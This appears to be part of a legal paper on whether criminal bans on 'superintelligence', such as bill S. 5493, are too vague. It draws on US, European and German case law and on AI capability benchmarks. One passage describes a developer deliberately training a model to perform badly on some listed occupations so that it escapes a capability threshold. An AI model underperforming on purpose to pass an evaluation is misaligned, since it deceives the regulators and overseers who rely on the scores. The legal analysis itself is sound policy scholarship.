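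In *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court limited this protection. Wilbert Rogers stabbed a man who died about 15 months later. Under an old common-law rule, a killing was murder only if the victim died within a year and a day. Tennessee's highest court abolished the rule in Rogers's own case and upheld his murder conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed 5–4, reasoning that applying the strict limits on legislatures to judges would prevent them from developing the common law case by case. It held that courts need only give fair warning, and that this change was foreseeable because medical advances had made the rule obsolete, most states that had recently considered it had dropped it, and Tennessee's courts had mentioned it only three times, never as the basis for a decision. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the Court had approved a murder conviction for something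 that was not murder when Rogers did it.

After *Rogers*, a developer charged under a new, broadly worded ban could expect little help from *Bouie*, because there would be no earlier decisions for the judge to depart from. If the first judge to apply the ban decided that "most domains" meant more than half the occupations on a government list, the developer could argue that this reading was unexpected but would struggle to show that it was indefensible. The better argument would be that the statute itself was too vague.

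### Lenity

A judge tries to work out what a law means before striking it down. Under the rule of lenity, if a criminal statute is still ambiguous after the judge has used the ordinary tools of interpretation, the judge chooses the reading that favors the defendant.

*McBoyle v. United States* (1931) involved a fairly new technology, the airplane. William McBoyle had sent a stolen one from Illinois to Oklahoma. Federal law made it a crime to move stolen motor vehicles across state lines, including any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An airplane literally fits that description, but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes read the law as covering only vehicles that run on land, because that is what most people understand by "vehicle". He refused to add airplanes even if Congress would have included them had it thought of them. A prosecutor who tried to bring a new kind of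 AI system under an old definition would face the same objection.

Judges disagree about how ambiguous a criminal law must be before the rule of lenity applies and courts read the law in the defendant's favor. The Supreme Court required a "grievous ambiguity" in *Muscarello v. United States* (1998). In *Wooden v. United States* (2022), Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that any reasonable doubt about the meaning should favor the defendant, while Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought lenity should rarely affect a case.

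The rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor, works best when a phrase has two or three possible meanings. A judge applying it to the Sanders-Casar bill would read the ability to "automate" AI research as the ability to automate all of it. The rule is harder to apply to "superintelligence." One definition might require a system to beat people by a wide margin in 60 percent of domains, and another by a narrow margin in 90 percent. Each would cover some systems that the other would not, so neither is clearly more lenient.

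### Adding to a criminal list

Congress doesn't have to name every forbidden thing itself. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby made a drug known as Euphoria in a laboratory in their home. No statute mentioned Euphoria, but the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had added it to the list of controlled substances by a temporary order, and agents found the laboratory while that order was in force. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld their convictions in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

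Congress created the temporary procedure in 1984 to deal with "designer drugs", which had the effects of a controlled drug but a slightly different chemical structure. Adding a drug to the list usually took 6 to 12 months, and traffickers sold the new versions in the meantime. AI developers could similarly change a model's design to escape a technical definition.

Under the faster procedure, the Attorney General had to find that listing a drug was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety", considering the history and scale of its abuse and the risk to public health. The Attorney General had delegated this power to the DEA. Listing a drug in the most restricted category also required finding that it had a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safe use under medical supervision. The government had to publish the proposal 30 days before issuing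 the order. The order lasted one year, and officials could extend it by six months if they had begun the permanent procedure.

The Toubys argued that only Congress can create crimes. The Court replied that Congress may leave decisions to officials if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. It left open whether criminal laws require more guidance, because the drug law's limits were strict enough either way. The Court also noted that defendants could challenge the order at their trial. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, thought the Constitution required that opportunity.

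The Toubys had no ex post facto defense because the listing came before the conduct they were charged with. A department of AI could use the same method to ban a particular training technique soon after researchers discovered it. But it would have to identify the technique as exactly as the DEA identified Euphoria, a single compound that a chemist can test for. An order listing "models likely to become superintelligent" would have the same problems as a statute in those words. The method also depends on the Supreme Court continuing to let Congress delegate this kind of power to agencies. Three justices called for stricter limits on delegation in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), but a majority kept the "intelligible principle" test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

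### Article 7 of the European Convention

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, including Britain, France, Germany and Türkiye. People who have exhausted their appeals at home can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. Governments may suspend some Convention rights in an emergency, but not Article 7.

Unlike American federal law, Article 7 permits crimes defined by court decisions instead of statutes. In *S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the court accepted a man's conviction for raping his wife even though English law had traditionally exempted husbands, because judges had been steadily narrowing the exemption and he could have foreseen that they would end it. The reasoning resembles that of *Rogers*.

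In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights considered unclear wording in a statute. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket that sold vitamin C, antiseptic alcohol, hydrogen peroxide and mineral supplements. French law allowed only pharmacists to sell "medicinal products", which it defined as substances "presented for treating or preventing disease", along with products for diagnosis or for changing how the body works. A criminal court fined Cantoni 10,000 francs.

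French appeal courts had disagreed about these goods. The court in Douai classified vitamin C as a medicinal product in 1987, then took the opposite view in 1988 and 1989. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time gave an opinion on cases before the Strasbourg court heard them, thought by 15 votes to 9 that France had violated Article 7. The court unanimously found no violation. It accepted that general definitions leave grey areas and required only that the wording be clear "in the large majority of cases". It expected people in business to take special care, which included getting legal advice. A lawyer could have told a supermarket manager that he ran a real risk of prosecution.

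A government defending a superintelligence ban would certainly rely on this reasoning, since the leading laboratories have plenty of lawyers. But the decisive fact for the judges in *Cantoni* was that, since 1957 at the latest, France's highest criminal court had never upheld a ruling that a product of this kind was not medicinal. Cantoni's lawyer could have consulted those decisions, but no such decisions would exist before the first prosecution under an AI ban.

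It is also unclear which cases would count toward the "large majority". If a court counts all AI systems, a ban is clear in nearly all cases, because almost every system in use, from spam filters to chess programs, is plainly not a superintelligence. If it counts only the most advanced models, whose developers are the ones with reason to fear prosecution, most of the cases could be doubtful. A defendant would argue for counting only the advanced models, and that seems fairer, because a law gives no useful warning if it is clear only to people who could never break it.

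In a 2020 advisory opinion to Armenia's Constitutional Court, the European Court of Human Rights considered crimes that a statute defines by referring to another text. Armenian prosecutors had charged a former president, Robert Kocharyan, with overthrowing the constitutional order, which the criminal code defined by citing articles of the constitution. The court accepted this technique as long as a person who reads both texts, with legal advice if necessary, can foresee what is criminal. It recommended that the reference be explicit and that the criminal statute itself set out the elements of the crime. It also held that the other text may not widen the crime. An AI statute could therefore refer to a published standard for testing models, but the organization that writes the standard could not use it to criminalize conduct beyond the statute's limits.

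### Proof of intent under Article 7

Courts can violate Article 7 even when the statute is clear. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), a former teacher challenged his conviction for belonging to an armed terrorist organization, the movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, which the Turkish authorities blame for the 2016 coup attempt. The decisive evidence was his use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Turkish law required proof that he had joined knowingly and willingly, but the Turkish courts treated use of the app as automatic proof of the whole crime.

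The European Court of Human Rights found a violation by 11 votes to 6, according to its *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023). It accepted the wording of the crime but objected that Turkish judges had convicted the applicant without establishing the crime's mental element. Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025) reports that the court built on this ruling in a later case involving 239 people.

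The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) extended the reasoning to a conviction supported by more evidence. Şaban Yasak had helped run student houses linked to the movement. The evidence included witness statements, an alleged code name, telephone contacts and a bank deposit of 2,000 lira. A smaller panel of judges unanimously found no violation in 2024, but the Grand Chamber disagreed. Yasak's alleged membership had ended by about the close of 2014, well before any court called the movement a terrorist organization, and the Turkish courts had not explained how his activities up to then proved that he knew of its violent aims. The Grand Chamber allowed judges to infer knowledge from circumstances but required them to do so for the particular person and period.

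An engineer could use this ruling if she worked on a model in 2027 that officials classified as a superintelligence in 2029. The late classification alone would not protect her from conviction, because the court repeated in *Yasak* that a state may convict people of belonging to a group even if it labeled the group terrorist only after they took part. But prosecutors would have to prove what she knew in 2027, and her job at the laboratory would not be enough proof. The Toubys' case was different because the DEA's order was part of the definition of their crime and had to come before they acted. Drafters of an AI ban need to decide whether an official classification helps define the crime or is evidence of a fact that was already legally relevant.

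### Germany

Article 103(2) of Germany's Basic Law permits punishment only if a statute defined the crime before the act. The Federal Constitutional Court reads it to require all four parts of the legality principle. In 1995, for example, it held that criminal courts had interpreted "force", an element of the crime of coercion, too broadly by applying it to protesters who peacefully sat down and blocked the way with their bodies.

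In 2010, the Constitutional Court examined the crime of breach of trust, which carries up to five years in prison. The crime consists of violating a duty to look after someone else's property and thereby causing a loss. The judges acknowledged that the wording was very broad but upheld it, largely because decades of decisions had given it a workable meaning. They told the criminal courts to keep making such broad crimes more precise and to require separate proof of each element. On that ground they overturned the convictions of bank directors who had approved a risky loan, because the criminal courts had treated the danger of default as a loss without properly working out how large that loss was.

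By the same reasoning, a German court could not conclude that an AI system was a superintelligence merely because its developer had built it recklessly. The prosecution would have to prove separately what the system could do.

The Constitutional Court was stricter in 2016 about a law on beef labeling. The law set a penalty of up to a year in prison for breaking European Union labeling rules, but let a federal ministry choose by regulation which violations were crimes. The judges struck the provision down because the ministry, not parliament, was deciding what was criminal. In 2020, however, they upheld similar provisions in Germany's food law, where parliament had described more of the forbidden conduct itself. German narcotics law also lets the government add drugs to a list, but under criteria that parliament wrote. Parliament could probably give an AI ministry a similar power if it first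 described the kind of system it wanted to forbid.

### What this means for a treaty

An international ban would have to satisfy all these courts, because each country would enforce it through its own criminal law. Even if every member copied the same definition from the treaty, courts could still find that definition too vague. The French definition in *Cantoni* came almost word for word from a European directive, and the Strasbourg court tested its clarity as it would for any other law.

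Courts may also give words copied from a treaty different meanings. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the American chemical weapons statute for putting irritating chemicals on another woman's mailbox, car and front door. The statute's broad definition followed the Chemical Weapons Convention and literally covered what she did, but the Supreme Court read it more narrowly, largely because the states ordinarily handle local assaults.

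Differences in how precisely countries require crimes to be defined would give developers a way to escape prosecution. Countries usually extradite a suspect only if the act is a crime in both places. If Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the German version of a ban, a developer working in Berlin could be safe from prosecution there and from extradition to a country whose version had survived. Treaty drafters could reduce that risk by using a definition precise enough for the member country with the strictest requirements.

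The Rome Statute avoids the problem of national versions because one court applies a single text. Article 22 limits the International Criminal Court to conduct that was already a crime under the Statute when it took place. It also requires the definition of a crime to be interpreted strictly, bans extending it by analogy, and resolves ambiguity in favor of the accused, even when the ambiguity is not "grievous" as American law requires. Article 23 allows only the punishments that the Statute provides. Article 24 bars prosecution for conduct before the Statute took effect in July 2002, and if the law changes before a final judgment, the version more favorable to the accused applies.

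The last of these rules could matter a great deal for AI, because a legislature might raise a technical limit as safety methods improve. Under German law and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which have similar rules, a developer awaiting trial for exceeding the old limit could ask to be judged by the new one. US federal law usually preserves liability under the old law unless Congress provides otherwise.

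The Rome Statute also offers a precedent for naming a crime before defining it. In 1998 governments listed aggression among the International Criminal Court's crimes but couldn't agree on a definition, so they barred the court from trying anyone for it until they had one. They adopted a definition in 2010, and the court gained the power to prosecute aggression in 2018. Negotiators could do the same with superintelligence, though a 20-year delay would be little help to people who expect superintelligence much sooner.

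### One sentence under three systems

A statute might say only that "no person shall develop artificial superintelligence." Because it sets no penalty, none of these systems would allow a prison sentence under it. The legislature might then add a maximum sentence of 20 years without defining the statute's terms.

An American judge would probably strike down a law that made it a crime to build "superintelligence" without defining the word. The term has no settled meaning, and Sanders and Casar themselves gave two different descriptions of it in one month. The government might ask the judge to save the law by limiting it to an obvious core, as the Supreme Court did in *Skilling v. United States* (2010) when it confined a vague fraud law to bribery and kickbacks. But the Court could find that core in years of earlier decisions. A judge has no such decisions to draw on for superintelligence,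 and would have to define the crime himself or herself.

The European Court of Human Rights would review an individual developer's conviction, since it cannot strike down a national law, so the outcome could depend on the developer. If a company's system outperformed every human expert at every cognitive task, and the company advertised it as a superintelligence, its executives would struggle to argue that their conviction was unforeseeable. In *Jorgic v. Germany* (2007), which concerned a conviction for genocide, the court held that when national judges interpret a crime for the first time, a reading consistent with the essence of the crime is normally foreseeable. Executives of a company whose model writes excellent software but fails at some simple tasks would have a much better case, because even with good legal advice they could not have known whether the ban covered their model.

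In Germany, the result would probably be the same for both companies. A trial judge who considered the law unconstitutional would have to refer it to the Constitutional Court, which requires parliament to define crimes more precisely as the penalty rises. The government could point out that the court upheld the very broadly worded crime of breach of trust, but courts had already been interpreting that crime for decades. The law's failure to specify a mental element would be less of a problem in Germany than it might seem, because German law requires intent unless a statute expressly punishes negligence.

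The courts would also differ if the legislature added the words "as defined by regulation". The Strasbourg court would mainly ask whether the developer could find and understand the regulation before acting, not which branch of government wrote it. An American court would also look for guidance from Congress, and under *Touby* a few specific criteria might be enough. The German court would probably still strike the law down, because the definition of superintelligence is the whole content of the crime and a ministry would be writing it.

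## Defining the crime by what an AI system can do

A legislature that wants to punish people for building superintelligence has to define the word, and the most obvious way is by what the system can do. The Sanders-Casar bill, S. 5493, defines it this way. Under *Williams*, a judge would ask whether each phrase in the definition gives the jury a fact to find, even if that fact is hard to prove. Drafters have to fix any phrase that doesn't. They can leave problems of proof to the trial, where prosecutors lose if they can't prove the fact.

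The phrases "match or exceed", "a broad range of domains or tasks" and "can easily be modified to exhibit" come from a summary the sponsors published, and the introduced bill seems to use different words. But the sponsors could adopt the summary's wording if they reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

### Which people the system has to match

In Sanders and Casar's summary, a superintelligence would "match or exceed human cognitive performance". "Human" could mean the average adult, an ordinary member of a profession, the best living expert or a whole team of experts. A model might draft better contracts than most adults and worse ones than most lawyers. If the prosecution's expert compared it with adults and the defense's expert compared it with lawyers, both could report correct results. The jury would have no basis for choosing between them, because the definition does not specify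 which fact the prosecution must prove.

The smallest fix is to name the comparison group and the conditions. The statute could refer to the median score of people who work in the occupation, given the same materials and time. The time limit matters because a model may outperform a lawyer who has ten minutes but not one who has a week.

The word "match" raises a lesser problem. Suppose practicing lawyers average 71 points on a test and a model scores between 69 and 73 on repeated attempts. Whether its long-run average reaches 71 has a definite answer, which experts could estimate more accurately by running more attempts. The difficulty is one of proof, and "exceed" would cause it too, at almost the same score. Drafters could require a margin of, say, ten points to keep prosecutors away from close cases. In choosing between "match" and "exceed", drafters decide how early the ban should apply.

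### Which domains count

A jury applying the phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks" wouldn't know which domains to count or how many are enough. Stan paraphrases the introduced bill as covering a system that beats people in "most domains or tasks". "Most" at least sets a proportion, but the jury still wouldn't know which domains or tasks make up the total.

The words "or tasks" make this worse. Law is one domain but contains thousands of tasks. A system might beat lawyers at most of those tasks, such as finding precedents and checking citations, and still be worse than lawyers at running a case from beginning to end. A prosecutor could count either domains or tasks, depending on which would produce a conviction.

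A judge who followed *Nash* might accept "broad" as a matter of degree, but only if the jury had something to count. Congress could supply a list using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks of more than 900 occupations. The statute could specify an edition of the database, select the occupations that consist mainly of mental work, and cover only systems that outperform people in more than half of them. Testing a model in hundreds of occupations would be slow and expensive, but the jury would know what it had to decide.

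Developers could also use the list to work out how to escape the ban. Suppose a model beats people in 52 of 100 listed occupations. The developer could train it to do badly at three of them, such as bookkeeping, insurance underwriting and travel planning, and bring the count down to 49 without making the model any less dangerous. Drafters could give more weight to occupations that bear directly on the risk, such as computer security and AI research, but the definition would then start to resemble the bill's separate ban on precursor capabilities.

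### One model, several scores

Even a named test can produce more than one score for the same system. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published scores of both 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

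The difference came from the harness, the software that gives a model information and passes on its actions. The foundation got the lower score with its Standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. It got the higher score with a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model during a long task.

If a statute banned systems that solve at least 90 percent of the environments, Astra would be legal by one score and illegal by the other. More evidence wouldn't help, because both scores are correct. The jury would need to know whether "system" meant the model alone or the model with a harness and, if it included a harness, which one.

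If the law counted only results on a standard harness, developers could avoid the ban by moving the forbidden ability into their own software. If it counted results on the best harness anyone might build, a developer could become a criminal because of a stranger's program. The smallest workable fix is to define the system as the model together with any software the defendant used with it or supplied for it. Under that definition, a jury would consider the 99.9 percent score if OpenAI used or supplied those features, and the lower score if it did not. A developer could still release a bare model and let customers build the harness, so a separate rule would have to cover easy modifications.

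METR's published figures raise a similar problem. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR can also calculate a shorter horizon, for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. In June 2026 it published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cautioned that the figures were not robust. If a legal limit fell between those figures, a jury could convict or acquit depending on which one it used, and only the statute could settle which was correct.

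Researchers also revise their methods. In March 2026, METR made a correction, described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, that lowered its time horizon figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. Under a 10-hour limit, a 20 percent correction would turn an illegal 12-hour model into a legal 9.6-hour one without any change to the model itself.

A statute could prevent this by naming the version of the test, the success rate and the method of calculation, but a fixed test goes out of date. METR said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. A law tied to those tasks would be least reliable for the most advanced models.

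### Models that someone could easily modify

A model that refuses to do something may still be able to do it. Developers train models to turn down dangerous requests, but other people can sometimes undo this with a modest amount of further training. If a ban covered only the abilities a model "exhibits", a developer could suppress a forbidden ability and sell the model to customers who knew how to restore it. The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", in Sanders and Casar's summary, would extend the ban to such a model.

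However, "easily" doesn't specify whose skill or how much money a court should consider. One modification might take a student an afternoon and $200, while another might take 50 engineers and $20 million. A jury could learn exactly what each one required and still not know whether it counted as easy.

American gun law has dealt with a similar word for decades. Federal law treats a gun as a machine gun if someone can "readily" restore it to automatic fire. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), the Eighth Circuit applied this to a gun that needed about eight hours of work in a properly equipped machine shop. Another federal law defines a firearm to include a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a broad challenge to a regulation that applied this definition to some kits of gun parts. The Court relied partly on evidence that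 a person who had never seen one of the kits took 21 minutes to make a working gun from it. The regulation listed factors for judging "readily", including time, expertise, equipment and expense.

These precedents suggest that "easily" could survive if the statute added similar factors. More precise wording would cover modifications that a person of ordinary skill in the field could make for less than a stated sum, using methods already published when the defendant released the model. The reference to published methods would protect a developer from liability for modifications that depend on techniques invented years later.

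The comparison with guns fails when the banned result is superintelligence itself. A government expert can convert a gun and fire it at a test range, but would have to build a superintelligence to show that someone could easily turn a model into one. The repaired wording would give the jury a factual question, but the prosecution could rarely answer it safely. The phrase would be more useful for lesser abilities, such as hacking, which experts can test on isolated computers.

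### Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

According to Reason, the introduced bill describes a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. "Could" sets no minimum probability, and "lead to" sets no limit on the number of steps or on how much other people may contribute. The ability to read English or do arithmetic could lead to superintelligence if researchers added enough other abilities. Two experts who agreed about everything a model can do today could still disagree about whether it met this test, because the bill again leaves unclear what fact must be proved.

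By changing a few words, drafters could make the six traits a complete list rather than leaving a court to read them that way. They could define a precursor characteristic as "any of the following" and move "could lead to" into the bill's opening findings, where Congress explains why it is acting.

A fixed list of six traits would let a developer escape the ban by building a system with a seventh that nobody had thought of. Congress took the opposite risk with its drug-analogue law, which covers unlisted substances that resemble listed ones. For AI, Congress could let the new department add traits by published order, as the government added the drug Euphoria to its list, if each order described the new trait as carefully as the statute described the original six.

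### Automating or greatly accelerating AI research

The first listed trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. "Automate" has at least two reasonable meanings: doing all the work of research, or doing any part of it without a person. Under the broader meaning, the trait would cover tools that have existed for years, including programs that try thousands of settings for a model and keep the best.

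The sponsors have used the idea of automating research in both a narrow and a broad sense. In the release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, Casar says that the bill would halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which suggests that AI would have to replace the researchers. The next paragraph describes current models as already able to "automate research", which makes sense only in the broad sense. Common Dreams describes recursive self-improvement, which Casar said the bill targets, as AI models building better versions of themselves "without human input". A court could apply the rule of lenity and choose the narrower meaning, so the ambiguity of "automate" is less of a threat to the bill than it first appears.

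"Greatly accelerate" is harder to defend against a vagueness challenge. A jury can't decide whether something is faster without knowing what to compare it with, and "greatly" sets no threshold for how much faster it has to be. Recent measurements show how much the answer could depend on the comparison and threshold chosen.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervise this work. On this evidence, a jury would have to acquit if "automate" means replacing human researchers altogether, because people still led about three quarters of the work, but could easily convict if it means doing part of the work. The company's lawyers could object that Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the 26 percent figure, though Anthropic itself published it.

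Anthropic's figure also measures how the company does its work, which doesn't establish what a particular system can do, as the bill requires. The share of work that Claude leads might rise because a new model is better, or because managers have decided to trust an existing model with more. Prosecutors would need separate evidence about the model they had charged someone with building.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which fits the words "greatly accelerate" more closely. Reason reports that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress doubled and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, AI would have raised the rate to more than 1.5 times its earlier level. A jury could find that this was an acceleration, but the statute gives no standard for deciding whether 1.5 times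 was "greatly".

Prosecutors and defendants would also dispute the baseline, because AI researchers were already using AI to write code during METR's comparison period. The acceleration might be larger when compared with research done without any AI. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, for which someone has already decided what to do and how to recognize success. A defendant could argue that it omits an essential part of research, which is choosing the question.

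A controlled experiment could settle some of this. METR ran one in 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. It recruited 16 programmers, gave them 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. The models were much weaker than today's, so the result doesn't show what current models can do. But it shows that a jury should be wary of engineers' impressions of how much AI helps them, and a statute could adopt the experiment's method.

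A more precise definition might cover a system that "can carry out an AI research project, from choosing the question to checking the result, without human direction". It could also cover a system that lets a group of researchers finish a specified set of tasks in at most half the time similar researchers need without AI. It would often be difficult to prove that a given model meets either test, but the jury would know what had to be proved.

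Developers could exploit the first part of this definition by adding a person who clicks "approve" between stages. Drafters could require "substantial" human direction, but would then need to define "substantial". They might do better to say that approval doesn't count as direction unless the person chose between alternatives or changed the plan.

### When courts struck down bans on experiments

The closest precedents for a ban that depends on what counts as research come from reproductive medicine. After the Supreme Court recognized a right to abortion in 1973, several states made it a crime to experiment on fetuses or fetal tissue. Federal courts struck down four of these laws because the word "experiment" or "experimentation" was too vague.

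| Case | What the law forbade | What the court could not determine |
|---|---|---|
| *Margaret S. v. Edwards* (Fifth Circuit, 1986) | Louisiana: to "experiment" on an unborn child or a child born as the result of an abortion, unless the experiment was "therapeutic" to that child | Where a medical test or treatment ends and an experiment begins |
| *Lifchez v. Hartigan* (Northern District of Illinois, 1990) | Illinois: to "sell or experiment upon a fetus" unless the experiment was "therapeutic to the fetus" | Which of several medical meanings of "experiment" applied |
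| *Jane L. v. Bangerter* (Tenth Circuit, 1995) | Utah: to use "live unborn children" for "experimentation", though doctors could test for genetic defects | Whether a procedure that also helped the patient was an experiment |
| *Forbes v. Napolitano* (Ninth Circuit, 2000) | Arizona: to use tissue from an induced abortion for "medical experimentation" or "scientific or medical investigation", with exceptions for some diagnoses and for "routine" examinations | When a new procedure stops being experimental and becomes routine |

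In the Louisiana case, the Fifth Circuit observed that doctors learn from ordinary treatment. A doctor who gives a patient a drug, records what happens and uses the result to treat the next patient could honestly call this both treatment and an experiment. The court concluded that the distinction between experimentation and testing was almost meaningless in medicine.

Dr. Aaron Lifchez, who treated infertility, brought the Illinois case. Judge Ann Claire Williams found several possible meanings of "experiment" in medical usage. The word could cover only pure research that offers the subject no benefit, or it could include a procedure that hasn't been tested enough for doctors to predict its outcome, or one that a particular doctor is performing for the first time. She noted that amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb to check for genetic disorders, began as an experimental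 procedure and later became routine. The law didn't specify when a procedure stopped being experimental.

The Utah case shows why drafters shouldn't expect judges to supply a missing definition. The trial judge had upheld the law by reading "experimentation" to mean procedures designed solely to increase a researcher's knowledge, with no intended therapeutic benefit to the mother or child. The Tenth Circuit held that he had rewritten the statute by choosing one of several competing definitions. It also found his definition unclear. For example, the definition didn't settle whether a procedure benefits a woman if it ends one pregnancy but teaches her doctors something that helps her in a later one.

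The plaintiffs in the Arizona case included doctors and people with Parkinson's disease who hoped for fetal tissue transplants. The exception for "routine" examinations caused as much trouble as the prohibition, because doctors could disagree about when a new procedure had become routine.

Much of this reasoning applies to AI. An engineer at an AI company who asks a model to find an error in the software that trains other models is both maintaining a product and speeding up research on its successor. If Casar's narrower bill made it a crime to use AI for "AI research", it would have the same difficulty as the Louisiana law. "Greatly accelerate", like Arizona's "routine", depends on a standard that changes as the field advances. An acceleration that seems great in one year may be normal two years later.

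The cases also weaken the government's likely argument that developers should understand technical language in their own field. Courts usually expect this of businesses and professionals, but the doctors in these cases were specialists, and courts still found that they couldn't tell what the laws meant.

But there are two reasons to think a court would be more lenient with an AI ban. First, the experimentation laws threatened constitutional rights concerning reproduction, which the courts took into account, and nobody has established a comparable right to build an AI system. Judge Williams, for instance, also held that the Illinois law violated a woman's right to privacy in reproductive choices. Second, the Supreme Court removed much of the legal basis for the stricter approach in these cases when it ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*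 (2022). A developer could still cite the vagueness rulings, because they did not depend entirely on that right.

S. 5493 also differs from the medical laws because its trait concerns what a system can do, while those laws depended on how to classify a doctor's act. A court could examine the system without deciding whether an engineer who used it was doing research. This difference helps the government only if the statute specifies the tasks, since the phrase "artificial intelligence research and development" also needs clear limits.

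States could have written better laws about fetal experiments. Federal rules on research with human subjects define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". That definition leaves some hard cases, but a court can apply it by examining how a project was designed. An AI statute could similarly define research as work whose purpose is to develop or improve a method for training AI systems, and specify whether ordinary maintenance counts.

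### Defining a ban by its outcome

Some advocates would avoid the details of capability tests by banning any AI that could cause human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, a lawyer argues that if only extinction shows that a system is forbidden, the law can't apply until nobody is left to enforce it. She wants legislatures to ban measurable precursors instead, such as autonomous replication, "scalable" acquisition of resources and "systematic" deception.

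Her argument works better against a law that requires the harm to occur than against S. 5493. The bill's alternative definition covers a system with the power to destroy or disempower humanity, even if that power is never used, so the crime would legally be complete before any harm occurred. The practical objection still holds, because prosecutors may have no safe and convincing way to prove that a system has this power before it is used.

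She supports her case with areas of law that intervene before disaster. European data protection law lets regulators fine a company for inadequate security even if nobody has deliberately broken in, and European product law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took every possible care. She adds that American export law punishes the unlicensed supply of restricted software regardless of intent. These examples show that the law can act on risk or without proof of fault, but they are weaker evidence that it needs exact thresholds. "Adequate" and "defective" are flexible standards. The European examples also mostly concern civil liability, and the main American export statute reserves its criminal penalties for willful violations.

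Her nuclear examples are more precise: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. She overstates how far treaties ban things at these levels. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the two weights to plan its inspections, and the missile figures come from an informal agreement among countries to restrict exports. The figures still illustrate measurable limits, but nobody can measure "systematic" deception as simply as an inspector can weigh plutonium. Her proposed precursors would need the same kind of revision as "greatly accelerate".

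She quotes an opposing view from TsviBT, another LessWrong writer, who asked whether fuzzy definitions of artificial general intelligence are really a problem when "the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time". Criminal law supports this view well, even for dangerous technology. A federal statute on biological weapons makes it a crime to possess a biological agent "of a type or in a quantity" that a peaceful purpose, such as "bona fide research", does not reasonably justify. The statute does not set a maximum quantity for each agent, and a violation carries up to 10 years in prison.

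She replies that society can survive a mistaken ruling about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive one about AI. She also expects lawmakers to treat an AI ban as product safety law and punish violations with fines. Companies would then "Goodhart" the rule by satisfying its measurements while defeating its purpose. She compares this with multinational companies that legally avoid most of the tax they would otherwise owe, and argues that the world can't risk companies avoiding 80 percent of an AI ban.

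S. 5493 would change part of that calculation, because an executive who faces 20 years in prison has a strong reason to stay well away from an uncertain line. Some supporters of a ban might prefer an imprecise rule for this reason, since a developer who doesn't know where the limit lies can't plan to stop just short of it. But the vagueness doctrine exists to stop the government from deterring people this way. Imprecise terms survive in criminal law when judges can draw on earlier decisions, as with restraints of trade, or when jurors can draw on common experience, as with dangerous driving. Neither source would help much at the first trial for building a superintelligence.

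Her demand for precision has a drawback that she only partly acknowledges. She warns that company lawyers will find ways around a blunt measure such as training compute, but they could also get around a precise list of capabilities. The more exactly a statute describes "autonomous replication", the easier it becomes to build a system that replicates in a slightly different way. Legislatures can reduce this problem by listing several overlapping abilities, so that a developer who avoids one definition is still likely to fall under another.

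### Broad laws and vague laws

Reason complains that S. 5493 would outlaw AI that the leading laboratories have already developed. That is an objection to the law's breadth, not its vagueness. A ban on all computer programs would be extremely broad, but programmers would easily understand what it prohibited.

The sponsors may well intend some of this reach. In the release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" several dangerous capabilities, including the capacity to develop biochemical weapons. A member of Congress who thinks existing models are too dangerous could vote for a law that covers them. Courts usually uphold a broad economic regulation if lawmakers had a rational reason for it. They apply a stricter rule against excessive breadth mainly to laws that restrict speech.

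A bill's breadth can defeat a vagueness claim. If a laboratory argued that the bill plainly covers its best model, it would be conceding that it had fair notice. Its lawyers could argue in the alternative that the bill is unclear, but a judge who accepted the first argument would probably reject the second under *Humanitarian Law Project*.

The two objections also call for different amendments. Congress could exempt every model released before the law took effect, which would narrow the ban but leave "greatly accelerate" as unclear as before. Or it could delete "greatly". The trait would then be much clearer, but it would cover any AI system that saved a researcher a few minutes.

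## Defining the crime by compute or by the lack of a license

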